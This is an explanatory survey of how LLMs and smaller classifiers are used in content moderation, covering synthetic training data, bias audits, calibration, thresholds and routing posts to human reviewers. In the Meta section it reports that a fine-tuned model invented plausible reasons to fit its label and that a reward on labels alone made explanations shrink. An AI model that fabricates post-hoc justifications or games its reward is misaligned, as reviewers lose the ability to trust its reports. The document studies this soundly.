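A teacher model still needs some human labels, and these are more useful when experts label borderline cases. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a summary of a Google Research post, reports that Google replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones, a reduction of about 220 to 400 times. A model with 3.25 billion parameters then agreed with the experts 55 to 65 per cent better than before. The 10,000 in the title is the largest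 reduction Google reported in production.

### Sony's training data for friendly messages

Sony PlayStation's classifiers tended to flag "celebratory identity speech", such as a player's message about being proud to be gay, because they had learned from past moderation cases in which the names of minority groups often appeared in abuse. The company used LLMs to write new training examples.

If 90 of the 100 training messages that contain the word "gay" are abusive, a classifier can do well by treating the word as a sign of abuse. Adding 80 friendly messages that use the word makes the word useless as a clue, so the classifier has to rely on the rest of the message.

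Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports that Sony used LLMs to generate, from past moderation data, a more varied mix of toxic and harmless messages about each group. He reports that false alarms affecting minority groups fell without a corresponding rise in missed abuse. Sony engineer Ratnakar Pawar presented the work in a seven-minute talk at Stanford's Trust & Safety Research Conference (2025). Bernard gives no figures for the improvement.

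Microsoft used the same idea before Sony's project. Its paper *(De)ToxiGen* describes a public dataset of 274,000 toxic and neutral statements that a language model generated to train and test hate-speech detectors.

*Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* found that models trained on LLM-written abuse did up to 30 per cent worse than models trained on human-written abuse, because the LLMs kept repeating a few insults. Those models had to rewrite toxic sentences politely rather than detect them. Sony also added its synthetic messages to existing data, so repetition may have done less harm there.

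### A second opinion before removal

An LLM can also check a classifier's decision before the platform acts on it. Meta announced in January 2025 that LLMs would give a "second opinion on some content", as Bernard notes.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts and half of them break the rules. If the LLM confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the platform removes 450 posts correctly and 100 wrongly. Precision rises from 50 to 82 per cent, but 50 violations that the classifier had caught stay up.

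*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) gives the absolute counts that company reports tend to leave out. The researchers ran two LLM stages on 7,525 Instagram messages, 40 of which people had labelled as harassment. The second stage cut false alarms from 156 to 109, which a company could truthfully report as a 30 per cent fall. The pipeline caught 24 of the 40 harassing messages, and 82 per cent of its flags were still wrong.

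### Small experts that vote

*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines several small models instead of adding a large one. It is an undeployed academic prototype meant for Reddit communities with no past removals to learn from. The researchers trained seven small models, called experts, each on a different community, and combined their votes on comments from 30 other communities. A router estimates which experts are most relevant to each comment. In another version, five experts specialise in types of violation, such as incivility or spam.

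The best community version scored an F1 of 0.72, and the best violation-type version scored 0.67. A single Mistral model trained on all seven communities scored 0.66, and GPT-4o scored 0.52. These scores are modest, because a model that flagged every comment in a balanced test would score 0.67.

One violation-type version came close to doing that. It caught 80 per cent of the removed comments, but its precision was 53 per cent, so it also flagged about 70 per cent of the acceptable ones. GPT-4o caught only 38 per cent of the removed comments, with a precision of 82 per cent. Its accuracy would be about 65 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the violation-type version.

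The evidence for the community version is better. When removals made up 5 per cent of the test, the Mistral-based version had an AUC of 0.90 on r/Overwatch and 0.71 on r/hillaryclinton, the researchers' best and worst cases. Both were 0.05 higher than the single model's.

The benefit seems to come from pooling the experts' votes rather than from the router. Scores for the community version generally rose as more experts voted, and when all seven have an equal vote, the router has no effect on the result. Using all seven takes about seven times as much computing as using one.

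GPT-4o then turns the votes into a short explanation for moderators. Goyal and colleagues checked 120 explanations, and all matched the recorded votes. However, the votes do not show why each expert reached its decision.

### Reinforcement learning at Meta

Meta's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* argues for specialising a general-purpose model with very few labels. Despite the title, the models in its main experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are small by Zhan and colleagues' limit. The three tasks come from Meta's production data, but the paper calls them only Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3. A sample prompt includes an account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts.

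Good labels are slow to produce. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

Meta compared ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples, called supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same case and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer's reward, *R*, counts relative to the others:

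advantage = (*R* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that case.

With a few hundred examples, this method often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The researchers say it reduced the number of examples needed by more than tenfold. Training seems to have helped largely by making the model more consistent in finding answers it could already reach on some attempts. On Task 2, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 72 to 82 per cent. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrank as the number of labels increased, so a platform that already has tens of thousands would gain less.

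The 100-fold figure depends on one experiment on Task 1. The researchers had a model answer each of 677 cases six times and selected the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. The paper combines this elevenfold reduction with the earlier tenfold one to reach the 100-fold figure. A platform can find such disagreements without labels, so it could pay experts to label only those cases.

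The method needs fewer labels but more computing power. On Task 1, the model's recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 17 to 65 per cent when the researchers increased the number of answers per case from 8 to 64. With 128 answers, it fell to 55 per cent.

It is hard to tell how well the finished models moderate. On Task 1, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 0.61 in one experiment and 0.87 in another, and the paper does not explain the difference. The introduction describes models that can surpass average human performance, but the results include no human scores for comparison.

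The paper reports failures more openly than most. When the researchers rewarded only the correct label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. It made fewer factual errors, but only because it made fewer claims. Starting with supervised fine-tuning preserved the explanations, but the model then invented plausible reasons to fit the label.

To counter this, the researchers also rewarded the format, length and quality of the reasoning, with quality judged by another LLM or against human annotations. F1 on Task 1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, although the margins of error overlap. Bad explanations can mislead reviewers. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* cites research in which fluent writing made moderators more likely to accept incorrect explanations.

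Reasoning also distorted the confidence scores that a cascade would need. The model's reasoning has usually settled the answer before it gives its label, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and few cases look uncertain. Averaging the scores from four attempts raised recall at 90 per cent precision by 5 points on Task 2, but it requires running the model four times. A method that needed less computation worked better on Task 3. The researchers had the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the evidence and then decide again, which raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 5 to 59 per cent.

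## Audits of where LLM moderation goes wrong

A good average score can hide errors that fall mostly on one kind of post or one group of people. Auditors look for such errors by changing only one thing, such as a word in the post, the layout of the policy or the model itself, and counting how often the verdict changes.

If a model flags the harmless sentence "Our new referee is gay" but passes "Our new referee is straight", the word "gay" must have made the difference. Auditors repeat this kind of swap in thousands of sentences and report the share of verdicts that change, or the average change in score. They only have to assume that both versions deserve the same verdict, so they don't need a reference label for each sentence.

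Such a test cannot measure how often these sentences occur on a real platform. It also works only when the sentences being compared should get the same verdict. An insult and a complaint about that insult may share most of their words but deserve opposite verdicts, so the auditor needs labels to test such pairs. Neumann and colleagues point out that people can also evade or manipulate LLM moderators, and these audits don't measure that.

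### Repeating a claim in order to reject it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "The vaccine alters your DNA" uses the claim, while someone who writes "It is false that the vaccine alters your DNA" only mentions it. Counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hate or misinformation, often has to repeat what it rejects.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on harmful posts paired with replies to them. On average, a reply repeated a run of three or four words from the post. The researchers asked the models whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation.

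They then asked whether the text was itself hateful or misinformation, a question closer to moderation. GPT-4 did better on this question, wrongly flagging 9 per cent of replies to hate speech and 10 per cent of replies to misinformation. Smaller classifiers made the same mistake more often.

| Model | Replies to hate speech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen (encoder) | 24% | 78% |
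| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier (encoder) | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 replies, in which GPT-4 would have misclassified about eight and GPT-3.5 Turbo about ten. That difference is too small to rank the two, but the gap between GPT-4 and the weakest encoder is probably real. In the misinformation test, which was several times larger, an encoder trained to detect fake news flagged 98 per cent of the replies, which makes it useless for moderating them.

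The models seem to have reacted to particular words. Replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged as misinformation were more likely to contain "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA", and also "please" and "correct". Replies that it passed were more likely to contain "fake", "lying" and "misleading". A polite correction may therefore be more likely to be removed than an angry one. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 also flagged 25 per cent of those with quotation marks and 10 per cent of those without, although only about 20 replies had any.

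Gligorić and colleagues reduced the error by changing the prompt: they explained the difference between use and mention, added examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. False alarms fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent on replies to hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 per cent on replies to misinformation. GPT-4 still caught 78 per cent of the hate speech, down from 80, and 90 per cent of the misinformation, down from 92. Examples alone removed almost half of the false alarms, which may be enough for a platform that can't afford to have the model write out its reasoning for every post. An encoder classifier can't follow such instructions, so it would need new training examples, as Sony's did for friendly messages about minority groups.

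Newer models had not solved the problem by September 2025. According to Bernard, Gligorić told a conference at Stanford that LLMs, including the latest commercial ones, typically failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15 to 20 per cent of cases. Bernard doesn't specify which question the models were answering. The figure is closer to GPT-4's error rate on the first question than on the second, so the share of counterspeech that a platform would remove could be lower. The current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out after that talk.

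### The names of groups

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. These services score texts on fixed categories of harm, and customers don't supply their own policy. The results are therefore evidence about ready-made classifiers more than about prompted LLMs.

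The swap test used about 35,000 sentences that named a minority or disadvantaged group and replaced the name with that of the dominant group. In harmless sentences, most of the minority names produced higher hate scores than the dominant group's name. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people and appeared at all five services. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". With a threshold of 0.5, an increase of 0.24 would turn an acceptable sentence scoring 0.3 into a violation.

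Not every group name had this effect. Words for Latin Americans mostly scored lower than "White", and the effects for women and Black people were fairly small. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

Much of the problem probably comes from the training data, as it did at Sony. In HateXplain, one of the datasets in the audit, annotators labelled 85 per cent of the sentences containing these neutral group names as hateful.

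Hartmann and colleagues also measured ordinary error rates. The HateXplain dataset consists mainly of short, explicit posts, while the ToxiGen dataset contains mostly machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs.

| Service | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | ToxiGen: missed | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
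| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | about 54% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

(The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33 per cent, but the accuracy and F1 score in the same table both imply about 54.)

Every service missed far more hate when it contained no slurs, and flagged far more acceptable posts when they used rough language. Lowering the threshold would catch more hate but also flag more acceptable posts. Even so, a lower threshold would have improved Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen, which was only 62 per cent despite an AUC of 83 per cent. Perspective ranked the statements fairly well, but its threshold was too high for this kind of speech. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds, since many customers probably keep the default.

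Google's service had the most extreme result for a single group. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people taken from ToxiGen, although half of the 400 were acceptable.

The swap test results did not always match the error rates. The researchers expected the word "Muslim" to have a strong effect because of Google's false alarms, but the swaps showed little effect. They suspect the service was reacting to related words such as "Islam", which the swaps left in place. A platform that tested only a short list of group names could miss this kind of bias.

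LLMs also make more errors with some groups than with others. The problem is smaller in GPT-4, the larger model, but it remains. In the counterspeech tests by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of replies defending Jewish people and 9 per cent of those defending people of colour, but only about 1 per cent of those defending women or migrants.

### Slurs that are not attacks

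To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues read 928 of their false alarms and 1,086 of their misses. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 6 to 27 per cent of false alarms, depending on the service, counterspeech for 6 to 9 per cent, and dialect, mainly African-American English, for 1 to 7 per cent. Slurs that members of a group had reclaimed made up 10 per cent of OpenAI's false alarms, 6 per cent of Amazon's and none of Google's or Perspective's.

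These figures are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't show how many reclaimed slurs a service would remove. If a service makes few other mistakes, reclaimed slurs will make up a larger share of its total. The sorting was also partly subjective. The researchers decided that 2 to 13 per cent of the supposed false alarms were hateful, and they were unsure about another 9 to 17 per cent.

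A small model trained for moderation can learn the same mistake from its labels. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on a combination of ten existing datasets. Their model, SafePhi, had a macro-F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard.

But they had to reduce the labels of all ten datasets to "safe" and "unsafe". One dataset is a collection of Reddit comments containing slurs, and 98 per cent of those became "unsafe", including comments that use a slur without contempt and comments in which the word has an innocent second meaning. A model trained on these labels will tend to flag reclaimed slurs, and this will be scored as correct on a test drawn from the same data.

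Some of the other labels are just as doubtful. The paper's "unsafe" examples include a tweet reporting that somebody had fired tear gas while a crowd shouted "peace and harmony". SafePhi and OpenAI's service flagged it, matching the label, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did not. A platform that wanted to keep up eyewitness reports from a protest would prefer the decisions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, even though they count as errors under the paper's label.

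SafePhi's lead is therefore weak evidence that a small specialist model handles sensitive language better. It did catch some sexism that OpenAI's service and Llama Guard missed, such as a remark that nobody should trust female football commentators. A fair test would need labels that separate attacks from other uses of the same words. A platform would also have to write that distinction into its policy or training data before it could expect any model to follow it.

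### Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments

Most moderation research uses English. Hartmann and colleagues note that moderation systems have often done worse in tests in other languages, including Hindi and Arabic.

In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) collected 4,500 comments on YouTube and TikTok videos, 1,500 each in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. They labelled the comments themselves, agreeing on 94 per cent before they discussed the rest, and labelled about half as toxic. They tested four LLMs, first with the comment alone and then with a short description of the video added.

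| Model | Toxic comments caught | With description | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged | With description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 79% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 69% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 63% | 4% | 8% |

Without the description, each of the four models missed more than a third of the toxic comments. GPT-4.1, the newest, missed more of them than GPT-3.5 Turbo did but raised far fewer false alarms.

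Describing a video to the models sometimes helped them judge the comments under it and sometimes misled them. All four models passed the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" on its own, but flagged it when told that the video showed a Serbian politician struggling through an interview. Under a football video, someone joked that a player deserved veteran status for a foul that had stopped a counter-attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini flagged the joke after reading the video's description.

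The description helped GPT-4.1 catch more toxic comments with little loss of precision. If 5 per cent of comments were toxic, it would catch 11 more of every 100 toxic comments, while its precision would fall from about 44 to 43 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo would catch even more, but only about one in six of its flags would be right. The longer prompts raised the cost by roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Somebody also had to write the descriptions by hand, which was feasible for 15 videos but would not be for a platform. Automatic summaries might work as well, but the researchers did not test them.

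It is hard to tell how much of this is a language problem, because the study had no English comments for comparison. A model would also struggle to classify an English remark about an interview without information about the interview. GPT-4.1's F1 score was 0.75 in Serbian and 0.67 in Croatian, although speakers of the two languages understand each other easily. Adding the video descriptions raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.80, so most of the gap between the two languages probably came from the videos and not from the language.

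Training on local speech can close a language gap, as it did for LionGuard 2 with Singlish, but nobody has yet shown this for the Balkan comments. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic suggest fine-tuning a model on their dataset. Its 4,500 labelled comments should be enough for a first attempt, since Zhan and colleagues used only 8,000 per community on Reddit. Current LLMs may handle slang and sarcasm better than the four in the Balkan study, which are now old, but they would still need information about what was in the video.

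### One post, several models

A post can stay up on one platform and come down on another with the same rule because the platforms use different models. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that LLMs often classify the same content very differently, so they don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech. In a study cited by *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes call this "model-dependent moderation".

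Machlovi and colleagues print 16 comments labelled "unsafe", with the verdicts of several moderation models. OpenAI's service flagged 11 of them, ShieldGemma eight and Llama Guard two. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard gave different verdicts on nine. The researchers chose these comments to show how hard the task is, so the models' verdicts would match far more often on ordinary posts. But borderline comments like these are the ones users are likely to appeal.

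The models disagree partly because their built-in definitions of harm differ. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each come with their own list of harms, and neither list was written for these datasets. Giving every model the same written policy should reduce the disagreement, but it doesn't eliminate it, because models also vary in how faithfully they follow a policy that permits something offensive. A platform could run two models and send the posts they disagree on to a person, but it would have to pay for the second model and more human review.

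### The luck of the training run

Two copies of the same classifier can label the same content differently even if they were trained on the same data. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Engineers usually pick the seed arbitrarily, but changing it produces a slightly different model.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as a popular public version of the same classifier and ran them on four datasets. On 34 per cent of the posts, at least one copy classified the post differently from the others. They repeated the experiment with a second classifier, kept 16 copies, and found disagreement on 24 per cent of the posts.

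These figures depend on the number of copies, because a post counts as disputed if even one of the 35 classifies it differently from the rest. Adding copies can therefore raise the share of disputed posts but not lower it. A better guide for a platform is the chance that two randomly chosen copies will classify a post differently, which was 8.3 per cent for the first classifier and 6.9 per cent for the second. If a platform retrained the first classifier with a new seed, about one in 12 of its decisions on similar posts would change.

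On a typical disputed post, about five of the 35 copies disagreed with the other 30, a much more lopsided split than you would expect from the judge flipping a coin to whom Gomez and colleagues compare these verdicts. The datasets were also unusually hard. The public version was right on 83 per cent of the posts in the dataset it was built for, but on only 58 to 68 per cent in the other three, where guessing would score about 50. Copies of a model that is barely better than guessing will naturally disagree often. But even on the dataset the model was built for, the copies disagreed on 29 per cent of the posts.

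Copies of the same classifier disagreed even about some posts that the human annotators had all judged the same way, so some of the arbitrariness came from the models. The rate of disagreement also varied with the group a post attacked. Copies of the first classifier disagreed about 35 per cent of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30 per cent of sexist posts. Copies of the second were more than twice as likely to disagree about a racist post as about a sexist one.

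Both classifiers are BERT-family encoders, although the paper calls them large language models. The finding therefore applies most directly to the small trained models that do most of the moderation on large platforms. A small model fine-tuned for one community probably has the same weakness, because its training also depends on a random seed.

A platform that prompts a large model instead of training one faces similar instability when the developer updates the model, as happened with GPT-4o between May and August 2024. Meta found that a model's answers can also vary from one run to the next. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero removes most of this variation by making it choose the most likely answer each time, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

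For trained classifiers, the usual remedy is to train several copies and take the majority vote. Gomez and colleagues found that, on average, 14 per cent of copies disagreed with the majority on a disputed post. If the same share held across all possible copies, two single copies would disagree about such a post 24 per cent of the time, while the votes of two groups of five would disagree only about 4 per cent of the time. Voting would help little with posts that split the copies evenly, and those could go to a person. Encoders are cheap enough to make this practical, since five copies of DistilBERT would still cost far less to run than GPT-4o.

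### Bullet points and punctuation

With policy-as-prompt, a platform can unintentionally change its verdicts by rewording its policy. Palla and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,115 playlist requests that people had typed into a music service and moderators had labelled. GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating", using versions of the policy that had the same meaning but were written in different styles.

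A version of the policy with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. Switching from plain text to a data format such as XML or JSON also affected accuracy. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though not in every category, so a longer policy seems to help only when the added text gives the model more information.

Two of the versions had almost the same overall accuracy but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed from one category to another. The version with altered punctuation scored 78.90 per cent, and the one with shorter phrasing scored 78.97 per cent. Each was wrong about roughly 21 per cent of the requests, so they could have disagreed on as many as 42 per cent if their errors had not overlapped. Palla and colleagues don't report the actual number, and some of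 the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

A platform that tidies up its policy document should compare the verdicts on individual posts before and after, because these can change while the average stays the same. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several plausible wordings and reporting the range of results. They also propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, so that the platform can later trace why it removed a post. These practices help the platform see the effects of wording changes, but they don't make the model less sensitive to them.

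Neumann and colleagues also warn that moderators in volunteer communities may start rewriting their rules to suit what the model can apply, until the rules no longer match what the members agreed on.

Encoder classifiers don't have this weakness because they don't take a policy as input. Small models that take one probably have it too, which would fit Zentropi's advice to revise policies when moving to its newer model.

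### When the provider blocks the post

Cloud providers run their own safety filters on what customers send. A platform that moderates with an LLM through a cloud service constantly sends harmful posts, so the provider's filters may also moderate them without the platform asking for it.

In Chou and colleagues' Bluesky study, Microsoft's Azure service blocked between 136 and 138 of about 1,300 posts in the rudeness test for each of the three models it hosted, or roughly one in ten. Google's service, which hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked a single post in all three tests combined. In the threats test, Azure blocked 255 posts for GPT-5, 279 for Grok 4 and 324 for GPT-4o, although all three received the same posts. Whether a post was blocked therefore depended on the provider and the model, not on Bluesky's definition of a threat.

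The researchers counted every blocked post as a violation. This is a reasonable guess, but it could cause false alarms in real use, because a victim who quotes a threat to report it might also trigger the filter. It is more dangerous for a platform's software to treat a block as a technical error and leave the post up, because the posts that escape moderation may be the most violent ones.

A better model won't solve this, because the filter is separate from the model. The simplest precaution is to record a block as a separate type of result and send the post to a person. A platform can also run an open-weight model on its own hardware, as Chou and colleagues did with two of their models, so that posts don't pass through a provider's filter.

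## Experiments on dividing decisions between machines and people

How safely a platform can automate moderation depends on the share of posts it decides without a person and the error rate within that share, both of which can be measured. A platform that automates 90 per cent of a million decisions with an error rate of 0.5 per cent makes 4,500 automatic mistakes. If it automates 99 per cent and the error rate rises to 1 per cent, it makes 9,900.

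The share of moderation decisions made automatically depends on which posts are counted. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, in which only 0.25 per cent of posts flagged for hate speech were handled automatically. But most posts on a large platform stay up without anyone flagging or reviewing them, and the automated share would be far higher if these counted as automated decisions.

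To see how the two numbers vary together, *Safety-Flag* sorted each model's decisions by confidence and measured the error rate on the higher-confidence half, as if people had reviewed the rest.

| Model | Error rate, everything automated | Error rate, confident half automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

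Half of the test items were harmful, so these rates would differ on a real platform. The comparison between models is more useful. Handing half the work to people cut Qwen's error rate by two-thirds but OLMo's by less than a quarter, because OLMo was often confident when it was wrong.

### When to remove a post automatically

Suppose that a post has a probability *p* of breaking the rules. Leaving it up costs *p* × C_fn on average, where C_fn is the cost of a missed violation. Removing it costs (1 − *p*) × C_fp, where C_fp is the cost of a wrong removal. Removal is the cheaper choice when:

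*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a forum considers a wrongly removed message as bad as a missed spam message, it should remove anything more than 50 per cent likely to be spam. For political speech, it might consider a wrong removal 19 times as bad as a missed violation, which raises the threshold to 95 per cent. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) treats a missed toxic comment as five times as bad as a wrong removal, which lowers the threshold to 17 per cent.

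A platform can also pay a person to look, at a cost of C_h. If the reviewer always decides correctly, review is the cheapest option when:

C_h / C_fn < *p* < 1 − C_h / C_fp

The table uses Yadav's review cost of 0.5 in all three cases. The costs for spam and political speech are illustrative.

| | Wrong removal | Missed violation | Remove above (no reviewers) | Send to a person | Remove above (with reviewers) |
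|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 1 | 1 | 50% | never | 50% |
| Political speech | 19 | 1 | 95% | 50–97% | 97% |
| Toxic comments (Yadav) | 1 | 5 | 17% | 10–50% | 50% |

For toxic comments, having human reviewers raises the threshold for automatic removal from 17 to 50 per cent, because the platform can send doubtful comments to review instead of having to remove or ignore them. For spam, a review costs too much to be worthwhile at any probability.

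The penalty assigned to each kind of mistake also determines whether a model is worth using at all. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo flagged 10 per cent of harmless items and missed 54 per cent of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19 per cent and missed 9 per cent. If 5 per cent of posts were harmful and both kinds of mistake carried a penalty of 1, the average penalty per post would be 0.12 with OLMo, 0.18 with Qwen and 0.05 if the platform left everything up. If the penalty for a missed violation were 10, the averages would be 0.36 with OLMo, 0.22 with Qwen and 0.50 if the platform left everything up.

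### How far to trust a model's confidence

The threshold rule works only if *p* is a true probability. Even a well-calibrated score becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. If a model is calibrated on a test set in which half the posts are violations, a post it scores at 95 per cent is only 50 per cent likely to be a violation when violations make up 5 per cent of posts.

LLM scores are often poorly calibrated. *Safety-Flag* measured confidence in two ways, by the probability the model gave its answer and by asking the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points for the answer probabilities and from 4 to 19 points for the models' own ratings. The ratings were closer to actual accuracy for every model, but the answer probabilities were better at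 picking out likely mistakes. Some commercial reasoning models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, don't provide answer probabilities, so a platform using them has only the ratings.

A simple correction called temperature scaling made the average gap 2.8 to 6 times smaller. It divides the logarithm of the odds implied by the model's confidence by a constant, which the platform chooses using labelled examples. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a reported confidence of 99 per cent would become about 85 per cent for the least overconfident model and 62 per cent for the most overconfident. The correction doesn't change how posts rank by confidence, so a platform that always reviews the half with the lowest confidence would still review the same posts.

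Yadav found a similar problem in an unnamed commercial decision model. When the model was 97 per cent confident that a comment was toxic, only 49 per cent of human raters, on average, had called it toxic. Recalibration reduced the average gap on ordinary comments from 33 to 13 points. Yadav also tested 14 larger models from 2025 and 2026, whose gaps ranged from 5 points for GPT-5.6-sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. That test used only 56 comments, too few to rank the models reliably, but it gives no reason to assume that an expensive model is well calibrated.

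A threshold that works for one version of a model may fail for the next. Zentropi therefore tells customers to reset their thresholds when they move to CoPE-B, which is more confident, and recommends using a labelled sample of their own traffic. A platform that kept its old 95 per cent threshold could remove more posts automatically even if the new model were no more accurate.

### Which posts to send to a person

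The obvious approach is to send reviewers the posts with the highest scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with sending the posts whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. They used BERT models trained on Wikipedia comments and simulated a reviewer who never made a mistake. The accuracy of the whole system is then:

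model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed posts that the model got wrong

If a model is right on 92 per cent of posts, and reviewers check a tenth of the posts and correct the model on 40 per cent of those, accuracy rises to 96 per cent. Kivlichan and colleagues call the share of reviewed posts that the model got wrong "review efficiency". It rose by more than 30 percentage points when reviewers were sent the uncertain comments first. On Wikipedia comments, this change improved the system more than any change to the model did.

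The efficiency advantage disappeared when reviewers could check a larger share of comments. The models made more false alarms than misses, so reviewing the highest-scoring comments first eventually caught more mistakes. Sending reviewers only uncertain comments also means the platform removes the most toxic comments automatically. If a person has to approve every removal, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending a mixture of uncertain and high-scoring comments.

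When violations are very rare, even the posts a detector scores highest may not be violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a representative sample of tweets, of which 0.29 per cent were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent of tweets with the highest scores. A person reviewing those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

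They then simulated reviewers who started with tweets that had high hate scores and were already attracting attention. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, reviewing in this order would have prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80 per cent of such engagement in German would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. The cost estimate is based on a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, and a slower review process than platforms probably use.

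A platform can also train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built one at Zefr, a company that checks whether content is suitable for advertisers. Their model predicts an LLM's errors from its answer probabilities, its stated confidence and two extra answers it can give, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. These two answers are also useful on their own, because an unclear policy needs rewriting, while missing evidence calls for a more experienced reviewer.

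They tested it on about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, of which 150 were wrong. We can calculate from the published scores how many mistakes each method caught.

| | Sent to a person | Mistakes caught | Automated share | Error rate in that share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| Best simple confidence rule | 331 | about 117 | 63% | about 6% |
| Trained predictor | 148 | about 105 | 84% | about 6% |

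The trained predictor therefore allowed much more automation at the same error rate, but the financial saving is less impressive than it looks. Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the predictor, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. Their formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, because it leaves out the mistake's cost and then also subtracts it. Counting each review and each missed mistake once gives roughly $120 with the predictor and more than $200 with the simple rule.

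The saving is small because a review was assumed to cost 64 per cent as much as a mistake, so reviews pay for themselves only if at least 64 per cent of them correct a mistake. About 71 per cent did with the predictor and 35 per cent with the simple rule. The cost of a mistake was an estimate of the business Zefr would lose when customers left, which may be very different from the harm to a user whose post is wrongly removed. On a second dataset, of videos, the predictor saved no money for three open models.

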